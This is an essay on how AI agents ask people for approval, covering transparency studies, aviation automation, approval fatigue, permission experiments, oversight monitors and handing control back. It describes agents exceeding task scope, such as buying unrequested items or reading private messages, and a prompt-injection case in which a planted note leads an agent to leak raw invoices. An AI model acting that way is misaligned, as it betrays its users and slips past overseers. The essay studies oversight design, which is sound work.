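In the manager's message, level 1 covers the old and new goals, level 2 covers A's withdrawal and the evidence for it, and level 3 covers the consequences of each option. Chen and colleagues suggest that levels 1 and 3 may be enough when time is short. This sounds reasonable, but Bhaskara (2017) points out that nobody had tested it, in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence department.

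Chen and colleagues don't expect transparency to always increase trust, since people who learn that a system is unreliable should trust it less. They want people to accept a system's good recommendations and reject its bad ones. A company should judge its request messages by whether they help supervisors do this, because a high approval rate could just mean that the messages are persuasive.

Mercado and colleagues report the best-known test in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles on simulated military missions. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a fallback. Every participant carried out eight missions with each of three versions of the display. The first showed only the basic plans. The second added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and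 coverage. The third also showed the agent's uncertainties, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

The agent's top recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions. The purchasing agent could be wrong for a similar reason. It may compare support contracts perfectly well and still not know that the company plans to abandon the software. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of this line of research, explains why giving reasons should help in such cases. If an agent reveals that it planned around a certain constraint, a person who knows that the constraint no longer matters can tell it to plan again.

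The table shows the results, based on Bhaskara's figures. The results for the basic display are approximate because they are worked out from the reported improvements. The last column applies the earlier formula for deciding when to ask, where *q* is the share of bad recommendations that people correctly reject and *r* is the share of good ones that they wrongly refuse. As before, there is a 90% chance that the manager would accept B, an unwanted contract costs €12,000 and a wrong refusal costs €4,000.

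| Display | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Expected benefit of asking about B, before the €60 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plans | about 76% | about 55% | about −€200 |
| Plus reasons | 87% | 67% | about €340 |
| Plus reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about €580 |

If the request showed only the basic plans, asking would do more harm than good, because the reviewer would refuse so many good changes. Adding reasons and uncertainty would clearly make it worthwhile. The euro amounts are only illustrative, since they combine an invented contract with a military simulation in which the agent was wrong far more often. But they do show that a request's wording can determine whether it is worth sending.

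Including reasons improved acceptance and rejection by similar amounts. Stating uncertainty made almost no difference to acceptance but raised correct rejection by 14 percentage points. Correct rejection usually matters more than acceptance for a change of goal, which is a good argument for including the sentence about the older servers.

Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. However, Bhaskara notes that the supporting information on the display was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. A language-model agent's supporting information may be inaccurate, so the agent should copy the termination clause into the message rather than summarise it.

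### When more information doesn't help

Later experiments gave less consistent results. Stowers and colleagues repeated the test with a slightly different interface and separated predictions from uncertainty. According to the 2018 review, people again performed best when they were given all the information, but this time they took longer to respond. Bhaskara is more cautious about the performance result because the original report didn't include the full statistics.

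*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017) tested displays for a simulated robot that carried a squad's supplies. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. They understood its actions and anticipated its next ones better when the display included its predictions as well as its reasons. Adding uncertainty brought no further benefit. Uncertainty may have helped in Mercado's experiment but not in this one because Mercado's participants had to accept or reject a plan, while these participants only had to follow what the robot was doing.

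Wright and colleagues tested how much explanation to give people working with RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third group saw both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour. In the first of two experiments, giving the reason led people to choose better routes and accept fewer bad recommendations, but adding the age of the report removed most of the gain.

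The 2018 review suggests that knowing the report's age made decisions worse because the age was ambiguous. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and participants could not tell which. A date in a purchasing request can cause the same difficulty. "A withdrew the product on Monday" leaves open whether A has since reversed that decision, so the agent should check again and include the result, as it does in the full message.

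In the second experiment, participants also had information about the alternative route. The reasons no longer helped overall, and they seemed to harm the performance of people whose questionnaire answers suggested they were prone to complacency. Perhaps these people accepted the reason instead of comparing the routes. A company can't assume that a good explanation will get careless readers to pay more attention.

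Participants in the first experiment also reported more trust in RoboLeader in the two conditions where they performed worse. A company that surveyed managers about which messages they trusted could easily choose the wrong design.

Predictions also had mixed effects. In another of Wright's experiments, participants guided a team of soldiers and a robot along a route. Those who saw how each choice would affect total resource use consumed more fuel than those who saw only the reasons for the suggested routes. However, those with the most basic display did no better than either group.

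The three studies in Bhaskara's review that measured workload found that the amount of information had no significant effect on it. The 2018 review mentions a different experiment, by Helldin and colleagues, in which showing a sensor's accuracy and uncertainty improved performance but increased workload and slowed decisions. None of these experiments tested a change of goal in an office. The results support including reasons, and probably the main uncertainty, but give little support for including everything the agent knows.

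### Getting the message noticed

A clear message doesn't help if the supervisor doesn't see it. Pilots often miss mode changes that appear plainly on their displays, and regulators have set requirements for those displays. The US rule for autopilots and related systems in large airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329, requires them to show the current mode, any armed modes, transitions and reversions. An armed mode is set to take over when its conditions are met. A reversion occurs when the system falls back from one mode to another on its own. Each pilot must be able to see the indications in all expected lighting conditions.

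Under the rule, the position of a selector switch doesn't count as an indication. A switch shows what the pilot selected, which may no longer be what the system is doing. An agent's dashboard can have the same flaw if it displays "Renewing contract with A" because the manager typed that as the task's title. The dashboard should take the goal from the agent's current plan and show it beside the approved goal.

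The FAA's advisory circular on the rule, which describes an acceptable way to comply, recommends that the display attract attention briefly when an armed mode becomes active, for instance with a flashing box for about ten seconds. It also recommends clear indications of reversions and reserves sounds for special cases. By contrast, the rule itself requires a visual and audible warning when the autopilot disconnects, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit.

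Armed modes have a useful counterpart in office work. If the agent plans to start negotiating with B on Thursday unless A replies, the manager should be able to see that plan on Wednesday. She can then object before the negotiation starts, which is much easier than stopping it later.

Displays that meet such requirements can still fail to get a busy person's attention. Sklar and Sarter (1999) tested whether touch would work better, with 21 flight instructors in a modern cockpit simulator. When the automation changed mode unexpectedly, a third of them received only the usual visual indications, a third felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third received both. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), the pilots with visual indications alone noticed 83% of the changes, and the other two groups noticed nearly all of them. The vibration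 cut the response time from about five seconds to two in one case, and by about a second for most other events.

The advantage was greatest when pilots were busiest, and their performance on other tasks didn't suffer. They could also tell which of two mode changes had occurred by whether the vibration was on the inner or outer wrist. Sarter reports that they misinterpreted only seven of 168 signals.

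Nikolic and Sarter (2001) tried a similar approach with peripheral vision, which is good at picking up movement and changes in brightness. They compared the standard mode display with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light along the bottom of the monitors. Both new displays improved detection without harming the pilots' other work. Pilots used the signal's colour to tell what had changed and misidentified only one of 576 changes, but they still missed a considerable number. A follow-up experiment partly explained these misses by showing that people are worse at noticing a new signal against a moving background of similar colours, much like that of a modern cockpit.

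Touch has limits too. Pilots sometimes missed a vibration on an arm they were using for something else, and Ohio State University mentions that vibrations from the aircraft could mask the signal.

An agent should reserve a distinctive signal for requests that need a decision and never use it for progress reports. In the experiment, a vibration on the wrist meant only that the automation had changed mode, but a manager's phone also vibrates for deliveries, group chats and software updates, so one more vibration carries very little information. The signal can be ordinary, such as a separate inbox or a ringtone that nothing else uses.

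The request can also indicate how serious the matter is. Sarter describes alarms that distinguish between a possible, probable and certain failure. These are better than on-off alarms at helping busy people decide whether to interrupt their work. An agent could distinguish "B may be needed if A doesn't reply" from "The renewal can't go ahead" in the same way. Each level of seriousness needs a fixed definition, or agents will soon mark every request as urgent.

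### When to interrupt

The agent also has to choose when the manager should receive the message. McFarlane compared four ways of timing interruptions, which he reported in 1999 and again in 2002:

- **Immediate:** the system interrupts as soon as it has something to communicate.
- **Negotiated:** the system announces that something is waiting, and the person chooses when to deal with it.
- **Mediated:** a go-between, such as software that estimates how busy the person is, chooses the moment.
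- **Scheduled:** interruptions arrive at times arranged in advance.

According to Sarter's summary of the earlier report, no method of interrupting people was best for everything. Negotiated interruptions led to the most accurate work on continuous tasks, but people risked dealing with the interruption too late. When interrupted immediately, people dealt with the interruption promptly and well but made more mistakes in the work they had been doing.

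A request that blocks work usually suits negotiation at first. The purchasing agent sends its request on Wednesday morning and needs an answer by Friday at 15:00, so the manager can finish what she is doing. She might postpone the request for too long, so the agent should switch to an immediate interruption while she still has time to think. If the decision takes half an hour and she may want to telephone A first, 11:00 on Friday would be a sensible time to interrupt, but 14:55 would be too late. A system should skip negotiation and interrupt immediately when the deadline is minutes away or waiting is already causing harm.

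The system can normally send notices on a schedule. The manager can read about the toner in a daily summary, along with everything else that needs no answer. The system should send news sooner if it affects something she will do before the summary arrives. For example, news of A's withdrawal shouldn't wait if she is meeting her department about software support at 14:00.

Mediation could work for both if the go-between judges correctly. A calendar may show that the manager is free when she is writing a difficult report. A wrong guess about a notice breaks her concentration for a few minutes, but if the go-between holds a request too long, B's offer may close. The go-between should therefore never be able to delay a request past the time when the agent would otherwise interrupt her.

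The form of the message also affects how soon people act on it. Sarter cites research by Latorella in which people were slower to start an interrupting task when it arrived visually, since text remains available and they can put it off. Email therefore suits notices and requests with days to spare, but not the last reminder on Friday. A telephone call is harder to postpone, though the manager will still need the written message to compare the options.

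The manager and the agent can settle most of this in advance. Shively and colleagues propose "working agreements" that specify who does what in each situation and when the automation should notify the person. For example, a flight-planning system could suggest a new route only when the difference in risk or cost exceeds a threshold, so that it doesn't interrupt the pilot over every slight wind shift. The manager's agreement might allow one summary a day at 16:00, requests by email with at least a day's warning where possible, and a telephone call four hours before the deadline for any request she hasn't answered.

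## Getting an informed decision from the supervisor

A supervisor can understand every sentence of a request and still approve something she doesn't want. Management by consent protects her only if she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. Experiments with pilots, and more recently with users of AI agents, show that people often can't tell the difference.

### Pilots who approved the wrong action

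In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict, and the pilots could prevent trouble by rejecting the automation's proposals or by intervening.

The conflicts were of two types defined in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break a regulation or another restriction on the flight, or it may be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, does more, or carries out the clearance in an undesirable way.

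Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at noticing implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

The likely reason is the habit Olson describes of checking only for what one expects to see. Suppose a pilot expects three changes. If the automation makes only two, one check fails. If it makes all three and a fourth, every check passes, and the pilot has no reason to look for the fourth.

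A manager could miss an extra action by her purchasing agent in the same way. Suppose she approves the two-year contract with supplier B, and the agent also accepts an automatic renewal. She checks the supplier, the price and the term, and all three are correct. The request should therefore list everything the agent will do if she approves it, and software should block anything that isn't on the list.

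Time pressure makes this checking worse. According to Olson, research on rushed decisions shows that people use less of the available information, examine it less thoroughly and tend to stick to one strategy. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, were short of time because they had accepted an unexpected change of approach. They meant to fly to a point called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a radio beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft almost reversed direction, and the crew took nearly a minute to notice the turn before the aircraft crashed into a mountain.

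Making approval easier can also make it less informed. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently part of the same research, that tested a system for loading clearances into the flight computer automatically. Pilots who used it knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice when they were cleared to "descend" to an altitude above their own. When the aircraft climbed, some looked for a fault in the autopilot. Entering the altitude by hand would have given them one more chance to compare it with the altimeter.

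The researchers also compared text and graphic displays. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, lists time pressure, high trust in air traffic control and low trust in automation as factors that made detection worse, but does not list display design. The effect of trusting controllers makes sense, because a pilot who trusts them has less reason to question a clearance. The effect of distrusting the automation is harder to explain. Perhaps pilots who distrusted it used it less, and so knew less about what it would do.

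### Waiting for something to go wrong

Management by exception spares the supervisor from judging every proposal, but she has to decide when to step in. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this problem in plans for future air traffic control. Under these plans, aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would intervene only in exceptional situations.

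No such system existed yet, so Dekker and Woods asked a group of four experienced controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to resolve an invented incident using a set of future rules and a mock radar picture. In the incident, an aircraft had lost its radio and its altitude reporting just after announcing a climb, and rush-hour traffic was heading towards the same area.

The group couldn't agree on where the silent aircraft would go. One controller wanted to take command of all the incoming traffic at once, but another said this would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would have swamped the controllers with messages. Taking command of only the nearest aircraft might have steered them into the others. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally suggested that the other pilots would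 see it better on their own collision displays, which left the controllers no part in solving the problem.

Dekker and Woods call the controllers' position a double bind. A controller who intervenes early doesn't know which aircraft the problem will affect, so she has to restrict many of them on little evidence. If she waits, she learns more but has time to direct only a few. They argue that experience won't remove the dilemma, partly because a controller who intervenes early never finds out whether she needed to.

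The study had six people discuss still pictures with no time limit, so it can't show how often real controllers would get stuck. It is more useful for showing why the decision is hard. Dekker and Woods found the same trade-offs with other incidents, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure.

The manager would face a similar dilemma if the agent announced on Wednesday that it would sign with B at noon on Friday unless she objected. On Wednesday she doesn't yet know whether supplier A will make an exception, so she has little reason to turn B down. By 11:30 on Friday she knows, but it is too late to look for another supplier. Dekker and Woods expect an alarm with any fixed threshold to go off either too early or too late. They recommend that the machine keep commenting on how difficult the task is becoming. If the agent reported on Thursday morning, "A still hasn't replied, and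 the only other supplier needs a day's notice," the manager could act while she still had a choice.

### What a high approval rate shows

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many routine prompts. The usual evidence is that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, a figure Flowhat's *Why Anthropic added Auto Mode to Claude Code* (2026) repeated in March. By August, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%.

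Neither number shows that users are careless, because most of the prompts probably deserve approval. Suppose 1% of them are dangerous. A reviewer who catches every dangerous prompt and wrongly refuses 6.1% of the rest approves about 93% overall, and so does a reviewer who catches none and wrongly refuses 7.1% of the rest. The approval rate is therefore almost useless for judging how well either reviewer protects the company.

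Measuring a supervisor's attention requires including requests already known to be bad. According to Hyrax, when Anthropic compared human testers with its permission classifier, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. This is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure, although Anthropic was about to make the classifier its default.

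The decline affects the earlier calculation about B's contract, in which there was a 10% chance that the manager wouldn't want it and leaving it would cost €12,000. Asking her would save €204 on average if she spotted 17% of unwanted changes, but only €60, the cost of half an hour of her time, if she spotted 5%.

Approvals that a supervisor gives when tired also mislead the agent about what she wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company that estimates the chance of approval from past answers should therefore leave out any that she gave in a hurry or without opening the request, because each careless approval would otherwise count as a reason not to ask next time.

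### Asking less often

If prompts wear people out, the obvious remedy is to send fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget and finds that escalating more actions can make a system less safe. This result comes from a model rather than observations of reviewers, but Anthropic's detection rates show how it could happen.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and four of them are dangerous and evenly spread. If it asks about all 100, the reviewer sees two of the dangerous ones while fresh and two while tired. She catches an average of 2 × 0.17 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.44 dangerous actions. Suppose instead that a filter picks out 20 actions, including three of the four dangerous ones. She is fresh for all 20 and catches an average of 3 × 0.17 = 0.51. She does slightly better with a fifth of the prompts, even though the filter lets one dangerous action through without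 review. Both results are still poor. Asking less often keeps her attention from declining, but it doesn't help her recognise a dangerous command.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool with built-in agents, has a filter of this kind. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, which isn't comparable with the 7% because that figure counts chats, not actions. These are all the vendor's own figures, and Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions the filter misses.

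When Cursor's filter blocks an action, it first sends an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to continue. This works well when only the step is wrong. But if the filter blocks a contract with supplier B because the manager never approved a change of supplier, the agent shouldn't respond by trying supplier C. A block caused by a mismatch with the approved goal needs to go to the manager.

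A controlled experiment gives weaker support for asking supervisors less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 people outside the software industry who each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the supervisor, including all seven that went beyond the task. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

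| | Every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excess actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The second group had far fewer prompts than the first but made no better decisions about the seven excess actions. The small difference in favour of the first group could easily be due to chance. Eighteen prompts in just over two minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

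The third group did worst, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked about. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already set the limits. The comparison isn't perfect, since Yan recruited some extra people directly into this group instead of assigning them at random. After correction for multiple comparisons, the group did reliably worse only than the people who approved everything.

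An approval in this study isn't always a mistake. The instructions didn't mention travel insurance, but a participant may have been glad to have it for $12, just as the manager may be glad to have B. Systems ask for approval partly so that people can widen the task. Yan's figures therefore measure how often people agreed to go beyond the original request, and an unknown share of those decisions was sensible.

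### Approving a plan

The supervisor can also approve a whole plan once instead of approving each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully. They may well do so, but a rejection rate, like an approval rate, doesn't by itself show how carefully people read. Plans may need changes more often than commands do, and rejecting a plan may be the normal way to ask for a revision.

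*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review more directly. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some participants could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve or correct each action as it ran, some could do both, and some could do neither. Three of the six original plans had flaws.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Depending on the task and group, 75% to 97% of their answers were correct for good plans, but only 3% to 27% were correct for flawed ones. So people trusted most plans, good or flawed, and being able to edit a plan didn't make them better at judging it.

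Letting people edit the agent's plan helped in one task and hurt in another. In the first, the agent had to make two currency trades, but its plan put both into a single step, so it carried out only one. Editing raised the share of people who got the right result from zero to 10–13%. In the second, the agent had a correct plan for setting alarms, and people who could edit it made it worse, lowering the success rate from 89–95% to 75–82%.

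The travel task shows that approving a correct plan doesn't ensure a correct result. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request while carrying out the plan. The success rate was 3% to 6% when participants couldn't step in during this stage, and 22% to 23% when they could. A manager who approves "compare suppliers, then buy the best offer" would have the same problem if the agent misjudged which offer was best.

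These results probably understate how well a manager can judge a plan. The participants were working on other people's errands with an old model, and the flaw in the currency plan was that it broke a formatting rule they had just learned, whereas a manager knows what she wanted from the support contract. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that approving a plan can replace checking the contract itself.

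### Showing what the approval would do

People also approve bad requests because the prompt leaves out facts that matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage to files by AI agents. In 31 of them, a user had approved the action from an uninformative prompt. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds this pattern across current products. Users get useful previews of plans and file edits, but when they are asked to approve a single command, which happens far more often, they usually see only the command.

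In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of better information. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and the request is wrong only because the agent put the raw invoices in the file several steps earlier.

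Each of 80 volunteers used one of four prompt designs to make 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. No design labelled a request as safe or harmful, so the volunteers had to judge for themselves.

 None of the designs labelled a request as safe or harmful, so the volunteers had to judge for themselves.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
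|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last design added none, but it put the user's original words at the top and stated the result of the earlier steps in plain language, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice rows. After adjustment, it did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the advantage may not be real. Each design failed in 7 of the 30 cases where the harm depended on several steps in sequence.

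Better-informed reviewers also refused more good requests, so the expected benefit of asking rises less than the drop in harmful approvals might suggest. With the earlier figures for B's contract, including a cost of €4,000 for each wrong refusal, it rises from €240 with the short description to €400 with the last design. The volunteers were probably also more alert than people at work, because half of the requests they reviewed were harmful.

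These results support showing the old and new goals together in a request. They also suggest adding a sentence that states the consequence, such as "Approving this commits the company to B until 2028." This remedy has more direct experimental support than any of the others.

### Asking for a choice, and adding a second reviewer

Offering options instead of a yes-or-no question has a little experimental support. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system called ConLeash, which offers permissions of different breadth. Only 3 of its 16 participants said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. Participants limited the scope of their permission 46.3% of the time with ConLeash and 13.3% of the time without it. ConLeash could then reuse those limited permissions, which eliminated 41.9% of prompts.

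This shows that people will set limits when a prompt makes it easy, but not that they set the right ones. The request to the manager could offer three buttons, for buying from B, asking A for an exception and letting support lapse, with none selected by default, so that she would at least have to decide which outcome she wanted.

The evidence for a second reviewer is strongest when the reviewer is software. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records an agent's actions and tracks which files the agent used to make others. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. It never reads the agent's own account, so a persuasive account can't get an action approved. Model-based classifiers also catch far more than tired people do, but they still miss some cases where a user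 approved something similar.

Neither Yan nor Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of adding a second person. If two people each spotted 70% of unwanted changes independently, together they would spot 91%. Their judgments won't be independent if both read the same message and it leaves out the automatic renewal. A second person is likely to catch more by comparing B's contract with the scope record, without seeing the agent's summary.

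### Should a person approve every action?

Some organisations may want to require a person's approval for every action an agent takes. Yan's experiment offers some support for this, since the people asked to approve each action blocked the most excess ones. They took only 22 seconds longer than the group with a filter, and they still let the agent complete 94.1% of the required actions.

Many users also want to be asked. Fourteen of the 16 ConLeash participants would let a model decide only in low-stakes tasks, and one wouldn't use such a system at all. Another participant said it was "better to be bothered than have catastrophic consequences". *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that when commercial agents don't ask users, they often rely on a model-based reviewer over which users have little or no control. But it also finds that constant prompting encourages people to ignore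 warnings and grant too many permissions.

Gomes and McPeak argue that frequent prompts create a safety problem because people stop reading them. People may also turn the prompts off. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. Experienced Claude Code users also rely more on automatic approval. A rule that requires approval for everything can therefore leave a company with no review.

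Asking the supervisor to approve each action is also asking the wrong question when the problem is a change of goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within all its permissions and still exceed the scope of its task. The purchasing agent may have permission to email suppliers, request quotations and fill in forms. If the manager approves forty such steps, she may never notice that together they lead to B.

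The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their evidence comes from different workloads. Yan's participants made 18 decisions about actions described in plain language. Anthropic's testers reviewed dangerous commands, and their detection rate was lowest after 50 or more prompts. Requiring approval for every action is reasonable for an agent that takes a few consequential actions a day, provided that each prompt explains the consequence, but it is a poor safeguard for an agent that takes hundreds of small steps.

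For most office agents, a company should require a person to approve any change of goal and any commitment that is hard to undo, and let software check the rest against the scope record. In the week that A withdraws its product, the manager would then have one decision to make about B, and could spend the necessary half hour on it.

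## Handing control back to a person

A person needs more information to take over a task than to make one decision about it. When the purchasing agent asks the manager about supplier B's two-year contract, she needs to know only enough to choose, because the agent will do the rest of the work. If the agent hands the purchase back, she has to finish it herself, so she needs everything the agent was keeping track of, including who at B sent the quotation and which forms are missing.

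When an agent hands a task back, the supervisor has probably lost track of the details, because she delegated the task so that she wouldn't have to follow them. If the agent has handled every contract for a year, she may also be out of practice. Agents tend to give up when a task becomes difficult, so she gets the hard part without having done the easy parts that would have prepared her.

If the agent needs only a decision from its supervisor, it should ask for one and keep the task. Handing the task back makes sense when the agent doubts its understanding or couldn't carry out the supervisor's decision anyway, for example because a supplier insists on speaking to an employee.

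### An autopilot that hid the trouble

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles on autopilot at 41,000 feet when the outermost engine on its right wing lost power. About four minutes later, the aircraft rolled upside down. The power loss wasn't an emergency under the airline's procedures. The same engine had lost power on two other flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude.

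The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed those minutes from the flight recorder. Its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) explains that losing an outer engine makes an aircraft swing and roll towards the dead engine. Pilots correct this mainly with the rudder, but the 747's autopilot couldn't use it for this. The autopilot could only hold the right wing up with the control surfaces on the wings, and it could turn the control wheel no further than about 23 degrees. It needed more and more of that range as the aircraft slowed.

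| Local time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | near the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, then returns to centre | 64° right |

The captain could have seen the control wheel turning, but his hands weren't on it and he didn't regularly check it. The wings stayed within a few degrees of level until about 10:14, and the heading changed by only about 4 degrees in almost three minutes. He was concentrating on the falling airspeed. The NTSB wrote that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

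At 10:14:50 the captain disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. The aircraft was already banked 64 degrees. Within four seconds the wheel had returned to centre, which removed what correction there was. When the horizon line on his attitude indicator turned vertical, he thought the instrument had failed, although the other two indicators showed the same thing. The aircraft rolled through a full turn and fell 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control only when he came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet and could see the real horizon. The crew landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

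The captain had flown 747s for 3,748 hours but had never lost an engine outside a simulator. His simulator training, like that at the major US airlines, covered engine failures but not recovery from unusual attitudes, so he had not practised the task he received.

The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine problem and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It considered fatigue, since it was past two in the morning in Taipei, but found that the evidence pointed to distraction and over-reliance. This seems fair, because his training told him to correct with the rudder and he had more than three minutes to do it. But he got little help from the design. At 10:13:10 the autopilot was already using 20 of its 23 degrees. If it had warned him then that it was near its limit, he would have had 100 more seconds to respond,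 beginning when the wings were almost level.

An office agent can hide trouble in the same way. Suppose it keeps the old software support going by persuading supplier A to grant one-week extensions. The manager sees "support active" every Monday, which is true until A refuses the fourth extension. The agent should also report how much effort it is making to keep things normal and how much more it can do, such as "This is the third extension, and A says it is the last."

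### How long people need to take over

Researchers have measured handbacks most often in cars that drive themselves on some roads but need the driver to take over when they can't continue. Takeover time usually runs from the car's request until the driver steers, brakes or switches off the automation.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined the results of 129 studies. On average, drivers took over faster when the situation was more urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only as a visual signal. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

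The effect of earlier experience suggests that companies could take a simple precaution by having each manager practise taking over a harmless task before she has to take over a serious one. That this would help in an office is a guess, since the experiments tested repetition within one session, not months later.

The average response time is a poor basis for deciding how much warning to give. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied takeovers without any immediate danger, using 26 participants in a simulator at 70 mph. They needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At that speed, the car travels about 60 metres in the shortest time and 800 metres in the longest. Drivers busy with another task responded more slowly, and their times varied more. The researchers recommend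 that designers consider the whole range of times (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

Zhang and colleagues found that the average and the spread of takeover times were highly correlated, so conditions that slow down the typical driver also tend to widen the range. In the slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), two of them, Martens and Zhang, note that the meta-analysis used each study's average, so some individuals could have taken much longer. They describe collisions as outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

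It isn't clear how many of the slow drivers were unable to respond sooner. There was no immediate danger in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, so some may have finished what they were doing first. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on the difference between ability and motivation. The difference matters for an office agent too, because a louder reminder may work on a manager who is putting off a handback but won't help one who is on a plane.

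Drivers can take over quickly and still drive badly. In simulator experiments, drivers who got less warning reacted faster but drove worse afterwards than those who got more. Drivers who had been using automation also performed worse than those who had been in control all along. Fatigue, alcohol and trust in the automation affect how well people drive after taking over, even though a tired driver may take the wheel promptly. Martens and Zhang note that their meta-analysis did not cover takeover quality, only takeover time.

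There are at least two times to measure in a handover: how long a person takes to touch the controls, and how long she takes to understand the situation well enough to act sensibly. In an office, clicking "Accept" is the equivalent of touching the controls. If an agent calls a manager ten minutes before a deadline, she may well click sooner after the call than if it had called two hours before, but she will know less about what she has accepted.

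### What a car does when nobody responds

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control the speed of a car on suitable roads while the driver does something else. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, according to the treaty record of the United Nations (2020). The regulation sets out what happens when the system can't continue:

1. **Transition demand.** The car tells the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. It also shuts off any built-in screen the driver was using for other activities. Before a planned event, such as the end of a motorway, it has to ask early enough that it could still stop in time if nobody responded. After an unexpected event, it has to ask as soon as it detects the problem.
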